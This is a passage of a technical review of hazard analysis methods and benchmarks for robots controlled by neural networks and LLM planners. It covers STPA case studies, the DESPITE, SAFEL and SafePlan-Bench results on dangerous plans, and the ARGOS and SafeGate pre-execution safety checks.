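Negri proposes a supervisor program that monitors the AI's input, its delay and the health of the sensors, and can slow or stop the robot. According to Negri, the new design satisfies all 8 requirements. This means that the design assigns each requirement to a component, not that tests have shown the requirements are met. In March 2026 the framework was still a proposal, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots. The pilot would be too small to recreate a zone with 50 robots, so engineers would have to test that scenario in simulation or in a later trial with 120 robots.

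Some risk would remain even if the robots met every target. Detecting 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios allows 1,000 misses, and a robot at full speed can travel up to 4 m in the 2 seconds allowed for slowing down. Designers could put a similar supervisor above an LLM planner, because the supervisor doesn't need information about how the planner chose an action. But a supervisor that monitors only distance, speed and sensor health would miss hazards such as a scalding bowl of soup.

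### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Some people can't hold the position that a breast X-ray requires, and staff can't support them because of the radiation. Stefanakos and colleagues are developing MammoBot, which uses two robot arms to support the patient. Most safety rules for robots that work near people aim to limit contact, but MammoBot has to hold a person, sometimes in an uncomfortable posture. Patients would also have little chance to get used to it, since they would use it about once every three years.

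The team first drew the procedure as a diagram with eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with help from radiographers, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity. They then analysed each stage twice, first using SHARD to examine technical and procedural deviations, such as an arm that moves before the system has checked the patient's posture. They used STPA only for the actions of the two human users. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient is still, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to rest.

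Analyzing the patient and the radiographer separately was useful because their errors need different remedies. Radiographers tend to misread the system's state or trust it too much, so the team added clearer displays and confirmations. Patients may be in pain or unable to speak up, so they need an easy way to interrupt. An analyst of the soup robot would likewise consider the person who gives the instruction separately from the grandmother who takes the bowl.

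The analyses led the team to tighten all 19 of the original requirements and add eight. For example, the original system had to keep the patient's posture accurate during the X-ray. The revised system must also block the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready. Of the 27 resulting requirements, the team credits 13 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

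Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. The counts are weak evidence for this, because the team divided the work and told STPA analysts not to repeat technical faults. For the same reason, the overlap of seven can't be used to estimate how many hazards both methods missed, as it could if two teams had searched independently for the same thing.

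Limiting STPA to human actions also excludes the robot's own commands from the analysis. One revised requirement is that the arms loosen automatically when the system detects discomfort. Analysts applying STPA to this command would ask when it is unsafe, and one answer is when the patient depends on the arms and nobody else is holding her. SHARD's guide word "early" could prompt them to ask the same question.

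The researchers based their analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, and they say the requirements still need verification. They have tried the prototype on a weighted mannequin and a team member, but no clinic uses it yet.

### Failure notes in a behaviour tree

A risk assessment is of little use if programmers never read it. For *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025), Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues worked with a large automotive manufacturer whose engineers often kept risk assessments separate from the code. Their robot is an arm on a gantry that picks parts from boxes and puts them on a self-driving trolley, in an area it shares with workers.

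One method starts from a rough behaviour tree of the task. The analyst does a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of each action and writes the results into that action's entry in the tree. For `Pick`, the failures are that the arm doesn't pick up the item or drops it, perhaps because the gripper is worn. The `_failureIf` field lists these failures and how to detect them, here with a force sensor in the gripper. The `_onFailure` field gives the response, which is to stop after a set number of attempts and call an operator. Causes and effects go into a free-text description. A programmer who opens the tree then sees the risks beside the action.

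In the published example, the only effect listed for a dropped item is a delay. For an arm that works near people, an analyst might also ask who could be underneath. Putting an FMEA into a behaviour tree makes it easier to read but doesn't add effects the analyst left out.

Five practitioners from four companies tried the method in one-hour sessions. They found it very useful overall, but rated it lower for identifying risks than for displaying them and passing them on to programmers. Two who already knew the robot found the tree too simple and used it less. The tree may have narrowed two others' thinking, and the researchers had to remind them that they could add to it. Three participants did not at first copy all their findings into the tree. Ghzouli and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether people find more risks with a tree than without one.

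The method could suit an LLM planner that writes behaviour trees, if the notes are attached to the robot's skills rather than to one particular tree. Every new tree that contained `Pick` would then include the force check and the call to an operator. The notes can't cover a step that the planner leaves out. If the soup plan has no cooling step, the tree has no entry to hold the warning.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

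In July 2023, a US Air Force test squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks. The networks had learned to fly through reinforcement learning in simulation. They received the aircraft's state and set how hard it pulled up, how fast it rolled and how much throttle it used. Bowers, a member of the squadron, and Thomas report the STPA that preceded the flight in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*.

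The team treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time", then asked whether the safeguards around it could cope. This avoids the problem of finding out what a controller believes. The safeguards included limits on each command, a mechanism that disabled the AI if the aircraft flew too low or at the wrong speed, and a remote pilot who could take over. The work took 11 days in three sessions, which included training in STPA. It revealed three weaknesses:

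- The limiters checked each command separately. They would pass two commands that were acceptable alone but unsafe together, and they kept no history, so they couldn't stop the AI from rocking the aircraft more and more violently.
- Testers couldn't easily change the altitude and speed at which the AI was disabled. To test the mechanism, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
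- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the AI was flying. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the AI was not in control.

The first weakness also applies to software that checks an LLM planner's output one step at a time. A limiter for the soup robot might accept any `WAIT` under ten minutes and any `HAND_OVER` to a person in the room, so it would pass the plan that scalds the grandmother. The second weakness suggests that the robot's designers should be able to lower the temperature at which its thermometer blocks a hand-over, so that they can test the block with lukewarm soup.

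The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the test procedures only partly addressed some problems. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design. They describe the safeguards as effective but imperfect. The three weaknesses are properties of the design rather than events from the flight.

A teaching example in the same presentation shows how two controllers can each act reasonably and still cause a hazard. An autonomous aircraft is low on fuel but aborts its landing because its sideways drift at altitude suggests a strong crosswind at the runway. The remote operator has a report of calm air on the ground, so expects a landing and doesn't order one. The aircraft never sends the operator its crosswind estimate.

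The black-box approach is probably the best model for analyzing an LLM planner, but it depends on having a safe response when the AI misbehaves. The XQ-58A could level its wings, hold its speed and return control to a pilot. Stopping doesn't always make a household robot safe. If it stops in the bedroom, the stove may still be on, and if it stops during the hand-over, it and the grandmother may both be holding the same bowl of hot soup.

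### What an incident record could test

None of these teams compared its list of hazards with a record of accidents involving similar machines. An accident after the analysis would be a direct test, because a reader could check whether the analyst had listed the unsafe control action and its cause. A single accident missing from the list would prove a gap. Many matches would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the list complete.

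To find the cause of an injury involving a robot with an LLM planner, an analyst would need more than a description of the injury. Suppose a database entry reads "woman scalded by soup from household robot". The analyst could match it to UCA-2 in the soup analysis but couldn't tell whether the planner had allowed too little time for cooling or the stove had failed to switch off. To distinguish these causes, the analyst would need the instruction, the scene description, the plan, the LLM version, the low-level controller's reports and evidence of what was in the kitchen.

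It may be impossible to establish why the model made its choice. Tracing a failure in a robot foundation model, such as a vision-language-action model, to the internal parts that caused it is an open research problem, according to *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026). Errors can build up because each internal error changes the robot's surroundings and therefore its next input. Retraining the whole model is expensive and may not remove the fault.

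After an accident, an LLM is easier to investigate if it wrote its whole plan in advance, because testers can rerun the same prompt without moving a robot. This requires the supplier to still offer that version of the model.

### Hazards that nobody counted

The case studies show that engineers can carry out these analyses on robots with learned components and find plausible hazards, some of which lead to better requirements. They can't show how many hazards the engineers missed. Negri found nine unsafe control actions for the warehouse robot, which would be an excellent result if there are ten in total and a poor one if there are 90, but the presentation would look the same either way.

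In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse 33 control actions of a remotely piloted model aircraft and found 73 unsafe control actions. They expected STPA to find more risks than the usual analysis for flight tests but didn't count how many each method found. They also reported that some hardware and software failures are hard to identify with STPA alone. They removed unsafe control actions that required several earlier failures, which kept the work manageable but excluded the kind of combination that a fault tree would show.

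The quality of the analysis is also unknown. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years, with disappointing results. They scored it on 70 items from a new industry standard for STPA, SAE J3307. Of the 68 items that applied, the project had not addressed 57, had partly addressed ten and had mostly addressed one. The team used STPA's vocabulary but had skipped most of the required work. The standard was only published in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start.

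Thomas and Young blame a lack of training, the absence of an experienced facilitator and poor planning. The scores support this explanation, and the errors in Negri's tracing suggest that even a specialist's analysis benefits from a second reader. But both auditors have a stake in the method, which Thomas helped to develop and Young adapted for security. They also present the XQ-58A study, which Thomas co-wrote, as an example of how to apply the method properly. If supporters credit STPA whenever an analysis succeeds but blame the team whenever one fails, no case study can count as evidence against the method.

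For a fairer test, engineers could plant a fixed number of flaws in a robot's design, such as a missing thermometer or a map that never updates, and give the design to analysts who don't know what the flaws are. The share the analysts failed to find would measure how much the method misses, at least for the kinds of flaw the engineers planted.

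## Experiments that measure how often generated plans are hazardous

Several research teams have planted dangers in robot tasks to test planners rather than analysts. They give an LLM planner a task that it can complete safely or dangerously, then count how often it writes a dangerous plan. These counts are the closest available evidence for a probability like P in the soup robot's fault tree, the chance that the planner omits the cooling step. However, they depend heavily on which tasks the team wrote.

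### A danger counter that the planner can't see

In DESPITE, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on tasks in homes, workplaces and public spaces. Some of the 12,279 tasks in the full set contain physical dangers, such as burns and collisions, and others contain what the researchers call normative dangers, such as a breach of privacy. The planner receives a PDDL description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The description includes facts that matter for safety, such as a child being near the table, but doesn't identify the dangerous actions.

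The program that checks the plan uses a second version of the task, which adds a danger counter d that starts at zero. Some actions carry a danger condition. When the robot performs action a, the counter changes as follows:

- d increases by δₐ if a has a danger condition and that condition holds just before the action
- d stays the same otherwise

In the knife task, `PLACE_ON(knife, table)` has the danger condition `child_near(table)`, so it raises the danger counter d, while putting the knife in a drawer leaves d at zero. A plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal with d still at zero.

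The researchers report three main measures:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it is dangerous.
- Safety (S) is the share on which the plan reaches the goal and triggers no danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share on which the plan triggers no danger when the program supplies any missing preconditions and skips any actions that don't exist.

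SI counts whether a model avoids the danger, even if its plan wouldn't run. S divided by F is the share of workable plans that are safe.

The main test used 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. These are some of the results:

| Planner | Workable plans (F) | Workable plans that are safe (S/F) | Danger avoided (SI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
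| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.2% | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best at planning and failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on 28.3%, according to the paper's abstract. The main text gives 28.7%, probably because that figure includes the tasks with no workable plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always reached the goal, but more than half of its workable plans were dangerous.

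The researchers ran the proprietary models in November 2025. Newer models have come out since, so the table describes the planners of that time.

Every task contains a danger, and the main test used the difficult ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. GPT-5 wrote dangerous plans for 18.5% of the test tasks. If one household request in 50 contained a danger this hard to avoid, which is an invented figure, GPT-5 would write a dangerous plan for about 0.4% of household requests. Even on samples of 100 easier tasks, the best of three other models wrote a safe and workable plan only 64% of the time.

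### Better planning and better avoidance

Among the 18 open-source models, larger ones planned much better but avoided danger only slightly more often. For each tenfold increase in size, F rose by 26.8 percentage points, S by 12.0 and SI by 4.5. Zhang and colleagues summarise the relationship across all 23 models as

S ≈ F × SI,

with R² = 0.99, meaning that the product accounts for 99% of the variation in S between models. They conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

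The conclusion is plausible, but the close fit supports it less than it appears to. SI always agreed with the strict safety verdict on workable plans, so the formula is exact whenever a model's workable plans avoid danger as often as its plans in general. This has to be true for a model whose plans nearly all work. The informative cases are models whose plans work only some of the time, and the formula gives values that are too high for them. For Qwen3-Coder it gives 53.2% × 47.2% = 25.1%, but the measured S was 16.8%.

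Qwen3-Coder's working plans were more likely to be dangerous than its plans that failed, possibly because the safe plan typically needs one more action than the dangerous one, which gives the planner one more chance to make a mistake.

SI is also hard to interpret for very weak models. An empty plan triggers no danger, so it gets full credit. Llama 3.2 3B was scored as avoiding danger on 41.4% of tasks, although almost none of its plans would run. The researchers examined 50 plans by hand, and their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger matched the score every time. But if accidental avoidance raises the scores of the weakest models, the 4.5-point figure may understate how fast awareness of danger improves with size.

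Reasoning before answering helped only some models. Turning it on raised DeepSeek V3.2 Exp's feasibility from 51.4% to 99.3%, but its SI only from 46.4% to 56.9%. Two Qwen models produced fewer workable plans and fewer safe ones with reasoning on. The three models with an SI above 70% are all proprietary and use reasoning, but their developers haven't published enough about the training to explain the difference.

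A planner's success rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety. If a team upgraded the soup robot's LLM and the robot completed more deliveries, the team would still have to test separately whether the robot lets the soup cool.

### Which dangers planners miss

Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on the full set to find out what made tasks difficult. They compared the easiest tasks with the hardest using Cohen's d, which measures differences in standard deviations. Long plans mainly made the goal harder to reach, with a difference of 0.99 for feasibility but only 0.21 for SI. The number of extra actions that the safe plan needed mainly affected SI, with a difference of 0.63, compared with −0.12 for feasibility.

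Planners therefore tend to miss hazards that take an extra step to avoid. For example, the soup robot can deliver the soup without cooling it first. An analyst short of time could start with these hazards.

Normative dangers were harder to avoid than physical ones, even though the tasks involving them were shorter. These tasks made up 15.7% of those on which all seven models avoided the danger and 42.5% of those on which none did. In the main test, GPT-5 wrote safe plans for 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers and 63.5% of those with normative dangers. In one task, a delivery robot should wait for a church service to end, but the planner has it interrupt the service. The researchers point out that no sensor measures consent or good timing. People also disagree more about such cases. Human reviewers had rejected 55.1% of the candidate tasks drawn from a database of social norms, and some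 of the planners' remaining errors may also be matters of opinion.

Adding irrelevant actions to the task description also made plans more dangerous. The researchers added between 2 and 64 such actions to 50 tasks without changing the dangers, and S fell by 18.6 points on average. GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its SI fell by 24.4 points. Nearly every action in a normal DESPITE task is needed, whereas a soup robot with 20 skills would have 12 that the soup plan doesn't use. The published rates may be too favourable to the planners in this respect.

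### Testing goals, effects and order separately

DESPITE scores only the finished plan, so it can't show whether a planner misunderstood the goal, didn't know what an action does, or planned badly despite understanding both. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities separately, using a framework called SAFEL and a set of scenarios called EmbodyGuard. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and 942 remained after a planning program and two expert reviewers rejected the faulty ones.

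More than half of the requests are malicious commands. All but the smallest of the 13 models refused at least 82.8% of these. The others are ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, such as heating a chicken wrapped in foil in the microwave, where the robot should accept the request but remove the foil first. Every model accepted all the ordinary requests, so safety depended on the plans they generated.

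The table gives the results of three models on the ordinary requests:

| Test | What the model receives | What it must write | GPT-4o | o1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The instruction and the starting state | The safe end state (score for facts about single objects) | 74.2% | 70.6% | 30.5% |
| Transition modelling | The task, and an action with its effects | The action's preconditions | 62.1% | 46.6% | 68.0% |
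| Action sequencing | The starting state and the target state | A plan | 41.75% | 44.75% | 26.25% |

The second test is the closest to a direct test for errors in a process model, because knowing how the system's state can change includes knowing preconditions such as "the foil is off". For malicious commands, Son and colleagues reversed the test and asked models for the effects of an action in a risky situation. The best model, o1, averaged 55.3%. Some errors came from too much reconsideration. For example, one model correctly predicted the effects of putting an object down, then revised its answer and added a wrong one.

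These scores measure how closely an answer matches one reference definition, so a sensible precondition that the reference leaves out gets no credit. They are also a poor predictor of good plans. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of all 13 models at stating preconditions for the ordinary requests, but only about a quarter of its plans succeeded. The model with the most successful plans, o1, was worse at stating preconditions than several others. A planner may state a condition correctly when asked but not apply it when planning. Similarly, a probe can find a fact in a model's internal activity that the plan doesn't use.

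The third test also needs care, because most failed plans in it were not dangerous in the ordinary sense. Of o1's plans, 55.25% failed:

| Type of failure | Share of o1's plans |
|---|---|
| A necessary step is missing | 34.00% |
| An action or object isn't defined | 12.25% |
| The plan doesn't reach the goal | 4.75% |
| An action doesn't suit the object | 4.25% |
| The steps are in the wrong order | 0.00% |

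Son and colleagues count missing steps as safety failures, but 24.5 of the 34 points involve ordinary actions. A typical mistake is putting soup into a microwave without opening the door. A program that checks preconditions would catch this before the robot moved. Only 9.5 points involve safety actions written for the scenarios, such as unwrapping foil. The share of plans that could hurt someone or break something is therefore probably well below 55%. The models in this study are also older than the best ones in DESPITE.

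### Hazards that remain after the task

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents SafePlan-Bench, a set of 2,027 household tasks in eight hazard categories. It defines a plan as safe if every action is safe in the state in which it happens and the final state is safe too. A robot that pours cleaner straight onto the floor breaks the first condition, because someone could slip. The second condition rules out plans that are harmless while the robot is working but leave a hazard behind, such as cooking a meal and leaving the stove on.

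DESPITE could miss a plan that ends with the stove on, because its counter changes only when the robot acts. The task's author would have to express the danger in another way, such as having `SWITCH_ON` add one to the counter and `SWITCH_OFF` subtract one, since DESPITE's formal rules allow an action to lower the counter.

Two planners based on GPT-4 wrote safe plans for 82.5% and 83.3% of the SafePlan-Bench tasks, so about one plan in six was unsafe. Across all planners, unsafe final states were more common than unsafe actions. UCA-1 in the soup analysis, a missing `SWITCH_OFF`, is an example of an error that leaves an unsafe final state.

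SafePlan-Bench's figure for GPT-4 can't be compared with DESPITE's figure for GPT-5, because the tasks and scoring differ. The much older GPT-4 appears slightly safer, but SafePlan-Bench's rate also includes plans that don't complete the task, and these can avoid hazards because the robot does little or nothing.

Huang and colleagues also trained three small models on pairs of safe and unsafe plans. After training, these models wrote safe plans 85–86% of the time, slightly more often than the GPT-4 planners. This supports the finding from DESPITE that model size isn't the main influence on safety.

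### Recognising danger in images and video

The planner in DESPITE receives text stating that a child is near the table, but a real robot would have to detect the child with its cameras. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared models on written scenarios, images and short videos, many of them based on hospital injury records. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. The best models were right only 74% of the time about whether a given action would raise, lower or not change the risk, which is similar to the judgement an STPA analyst makes for each control action. Accuracy also fell on video, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

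For the image test, the researchers told the model a limit of the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asked it to point to objects the robot could handle. The answers broke the limit in 38.6–75% of cases, depending on the model. A planner given a correct written safety constraint may therefore still break it by misjudging the objects in an image.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested three general-purpose models on recordings of real mobile robots. The models had to label 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best setting labelled 73% of the moments correctly, but no setting recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe ones. The high accuracy comes mostly from safe moments, which are common and easier to label.

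The researchers suggest that blurred or blocked views make the moment of near-contact hard to recognise, and that a warning beforehand would be more useful anyway. They therefore checked for warnings before 86 unsafe events. In the setting with the most useful warnings, the results were:

| Result | Events |
|---|---|
| Warning at a useful time | 19 |
| Warning too early | 49 |
| Warning too late | 11 |
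| No warning | 7 |

Other settings missed only two events, but a model that warned constantly would miss none. Farooq and colleagues conclude that such models can support early safety monitoring. That seems optimistic for these three models without further training, because they gave useful warnings for at most 22% of events.

### The errors by type of unsafe control action

None of these teams used STPA, but most of the planning errors they describe fit its four types of unsafe control action:

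| Type of UCA | Examples from the experiments | Can a test without a clock include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provides a harmful action | Puts a knife within a child's reach; pours cleaner onto the floor | Yes |
| Doesn't provide a needed action | Adds salt without checking how salty the dish is; leaves the stove on | Yes, if the test also checks later actions or the final state |
| Wrong order, too early or too late | Turns on the microwave before removing the foil | Order only |
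| Lasts too long or stops too soon | None | No, unless the author divides the action into counted parts |

Some errors fit more than one row, so counts by type depend partly on who sorts the errors. An analyst could record the salt error as a missing check or as "provides `ADD_SALT` when the dish is already salty". In the second version, the missing check becomes part of the loss scenario.

Errors purely in the order of steps seem to be rare. In SAFEL, they affected between 0% and 6.75% of the plans from the five best models, while missing steps affected 29.5–42.25%. If this holds for newer planners, an analyst will find more errors by looking for missing steps than by rearranging the steps in the plan.

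The count for timing is low for a different reason. Most of these tests can't detect timing hazards. *SafeMind* (2025) includes time limits but counts them in steps. One of its instructions requires the robot to pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. In the soup plan, `SWITCH_OFF` comes two steps after `SWITCH_ON`, so the plan would satisfy a two-step limit on heating whether `WAIT` lasted five minutes or an hour.

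Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DESPITE can't represent continuous processes, such as soup heating up. A task could imitate heating with an action like `HEAT_ONE_MINUTE` that adds a fixed amount to the temperature. But the task description would then give the planner the soup's heating rate, which the soup robot's planner lacks.

The video tests do measure timing. Jindal and colleagues asked models for the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. This measures how well a model judges events it watches, not how well it times its own actions. These experiments give no rate for UCA-5, the excessive heating that caused the original soup accident.

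### Hazards written in beforehand

A planner passes a DESPITE task if it avoids the dangers that the task's author listed. The plan that puts the knife in a drawer counts as safe, although many small children can open drawers. The experiments therefore measure how often planners cause known hazards. They can't show whether STPA or a fault tree would have found those hazards, or which others are missing from the list.

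The experiments also cover few of the possible causes of hazardous plans. In Thomas's classification of loss scenarios, most dangerous plans in DESPITE belong to class 1, in which the controller gives the command even though its input shows the context. The original soup accident belongs to class 2, because nothing in the planner's input showed that the soup was scalding. Lost commands and slipping grippers don't occur, since no robot carries out the plans. Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on failures in real use, because a planner that fails with complete information is unlikely to do better with a camera. That argument is reasonable for any single task, but it doesn't hold for the overall rate, because the researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty.

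Huang and colleagues searched for hazards in a more open-ended way. Before writing SafePlan-Bench, they had several planners write plans for existing household tasks and had people judge whether the plans were safe. The judges had definitions of the eight hazard categories but no list of specific dangers. They rated 16.3% of one GPT-4 planner's plans unsafe on tasks from the VirtualHome simulator and 19.8% on tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. With safety instructions added to the prompt, the figures fell to 11.6% and 15.5%.

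One of the hazards was a refrigerator door that the robot left open. The researchers note that people might not list this hazard when brainstorming, because they assume anyone who takes out food will close the door. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if the planner doesn't provide `CLOSE(refrigerator)`, but only if that action is in the control structure. Reading real plans is an easy way to find such omissions, although nobody knows which hazards these readers missed.

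With a small change, DESPITE could also test the analysts. Each of its danger conditions pairs an action with a context, as a UCA does: "provides `PLACE_ON(knife, table)` when a child is near the table". Researchers could give analysts the tasks without the danger conditions, ask for a list of UCAs, and count how many of the hidden conditions appear in it. Reviewers would also need to judge the UCAs that match no hidden condition, since some would be real dangers that the task's author overlooked.

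## Experiments with automatic hazard analysis before a plan is carried out

Some researchers run a new hazard analysis for every command before the robot acts. Test designers can list a task's dangers before any planner sees it, but nobody does this for a request made in a kitchen. An analysis from the design stage covers the robot's skills only in the contexts its analysts thought of. The objects, people and rooms in a household may fit none of those contexts, and they differ from one instruction to the next. A human analyst would be too slow, so a language model does much of the analysis. The designs differ mainly in what they use to guide or check the model.

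### Deriving hazards from attributes

Hazard analysis and risk assessment, a common starting point in industry, goes through a list of the product's functions. *ARGOS* replaces this list with the attributes of whatever the instruction mentions. Chen, Li and colleagues, who built it, use the example of delivering hot soup while a child is playing. The method has four steps:

1. A parser picks out the main units of the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery".
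2. A program compares each unit with a rule base that experts wrote, and copies the attributes of any entry that matches closely. A child, for instance, is 80–120 cm tall and can accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds.
3. An LLM receives one, two or three of these factors, along with the robot's technical limits, and describes an accident they could cause. When it receives two, the accident must become impossible if either is absent.
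4. The software looks up related clauses of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. The LLM then writes a requirement that would prevent the accident and that the robot's hardware can meet.

In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, and the obvious safeguard, an emergency stop, spills the soup and burns the child. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while it carries something hot.

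An analyst who considered braking and carrying separately could easily miss this. But the example also shows how much the method depends on the instruction, which already mentions hot soup and a child. The prompt forbids the LLM to introduce any object, state or event that the scenario doesn't mention or need. This rule keeps the accidents realistic, but it excludes a child in the corridor when someone says only "warm the soup and take it to my grandmother". The rule base has an entry for drowsy people, who grip with less than 10 newtons and take more than 1.5 seconds to react to a touch. That entry would help if the text mentioned that the grandmother was sleepy.

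The researchers started from 48 scenarios that they had chosen for their vulnerable people, risky objects or difficult surroundings, and expanded them into 365 accidents. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the results from 1 to 10. Three human reviewers also scored a sample of 108 accidents without knowing which method had produced each one. For the discovery of rare or hidden risks, the scores on this sample were:

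| Method | LLM judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |
| LLM with a plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| LLM told to reason step by step | 6.66 | 5.29 |

The reviewers disliked the step-by-step answers because they were repetitive. In one case, the LLM described six variations of the same slipping accident. The LLM judge rated the step-by-step answers above the plain ones, so its scores may not reliably measure how many different hazards a method finds.

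ARGOS scored highest with both kinds of judge, but humans rated it only 0.83 points above the plain prompt, and each method's scores vary by more than two points around their average. If the reviewers saw 36 accidents from each method, chance could explain the 0.83-point lead. ARGOS's lead over step-by-step reasoning is more convincing.

In a separate test of the requirements, judged only by an LLM, the full method scored 7.97 and a version without the ISO clauses scored 7.85. A version with the ISO clauses but without the attributes scored 7.28, slightly below the plain prompt's 7.38. The attributes therefore seem to account for most of the improvement over the plain prompt. Nobody compared the accidents with an independent list, so the scores measure the quality of the listed hazards but not how many are missing. Chen and colleagues intend the method to assist human experts, who could remove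 bad requirements before a robot used them.

### SafeGate: from a command to a decision

SafeGate, the system Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, makes its decision without an expert present. It looks for hazards in a command and then tries to keep people from being exposed to them. The paper uses "hazard" in the ISO 12100 sense of a potential source of harm.

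An LLM receives the command, the scene description, a profile of the person being served and a statement of the robot's abilities. It fills in a matrix of three levels by four categories. At the task level it considers only the command, at the next level it adds the scene, and at the last level it adds the user. For each level it looks for four kinds of hazard:

- Physical hazards could injure someone or damage something.
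- Psychological hazards include fright, loss of privacy and loss of dignity.
- Operational hazards arise when the task is beyond what the robot can safely do.
- Consequential hazards remain after the action, such as an object left where someone could trip over it.

For each hazard, the LLM records the severity, whether anything can prevent it, and its own confidence. It also lists missing information, and is prompted to report unknown facts about the user rather than assume they are harmless. For the soup command, it should report that nobody has said whether the grandmother is awake or can hold a full bowl. An STPA analyst would find the same gap by asking what information the planner needs.

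Next, SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A template contains conditions that would prevent the hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. A conventional program then applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard can't be prevented | Reject the command |
| Nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented | Ask the user |
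| A hazard matches no template | Wait until the user adds a template |
| Critical information is missing | Ask the user |
| The LLM suspects a critical hazard but isn't sure | Ask the user |
| None of these applies | Authorise the command |

The program always gives the same decision for the same inputs, but most of those inputs come from the LLM. If the LLM fails to identify the danger of hot soup, no rule will cover it, and the program will authorise the command under the last row. The third row is safer because the program blocks the command when the LLM has identified a hazard that the library doesn't cover. However, the user must then write the missing conditions, and may not have the safety engineering skills to do it well.

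#### The contract and the check of the plan

For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the templates into a contract. The soup robot's contract might contain:

- An invariant, which must hold in every state: the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen.
- A guard, which must hold before a particular action: the soup isn't scalding before `HAND_OVER`.
- An abort condition, which must never occur: the robot is holding scalding soup within a metre of a child.

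The LLM planner receives these conditions as text and writes a plan. A program then checks the plan by symbolic execution, updating a list of facts after each action without moving the robot. The facts include the robot's location, what it is holding, which objects are hot, how near people are, which doors are open, and which appliances are on. In the original soup plan, the guard would fail before step 8 if the program's rules classify soup as scalding after five minutes on the stove. The planner can then try to repair the plan. If repair fails a set number of times, SafeGate rejects the command.

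A monitor checks the same contract while the robot moves. If a condition fails, the monitor halts the robot and blocks every later action. This prevents the planner from overriding the halt, but if a child came too close while the soup was heating, the monitor would also block `SWITCH_OFF`, and the robot would be unable to switch off the stove. The designers would need to specify a safe shutdown for each stage of the task.

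#### Results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 invented tasks that experts had labelled. They compared it with two LLMs that made the decision alone and with two systems based on written rules, SELP and RoboGuard. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked or waited |
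|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | It can't ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | It can't ask |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, which is compatible with a true authorisation rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). GPT-4o, working without a matrix, a template or a gate, also authorised none. SafeGate's advantage over GPT-4o was therefore in authorising many more harmless commands.

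The tradeoff was that SafeGate asked fewer questions. The correct response to an ambiguous command was to ask for more information. The percentages imply 46 such commands, and SafeGate asked about 13 of them, compared with 42 for GPT-4o. If either rejecting an unsafe command or asking about it counts as correct, SafeGate responded correctly to 190 commands and GPT-4o to 185. The totals are close because SafeGate asked 34 fewer unnecessary questions than GPT-4o but also 29 fewer useful ones. Which system is better depends on what the ambiguous commands involve, because an unnecessary question wastes a little time, whereas a missing one could lead to a scald.

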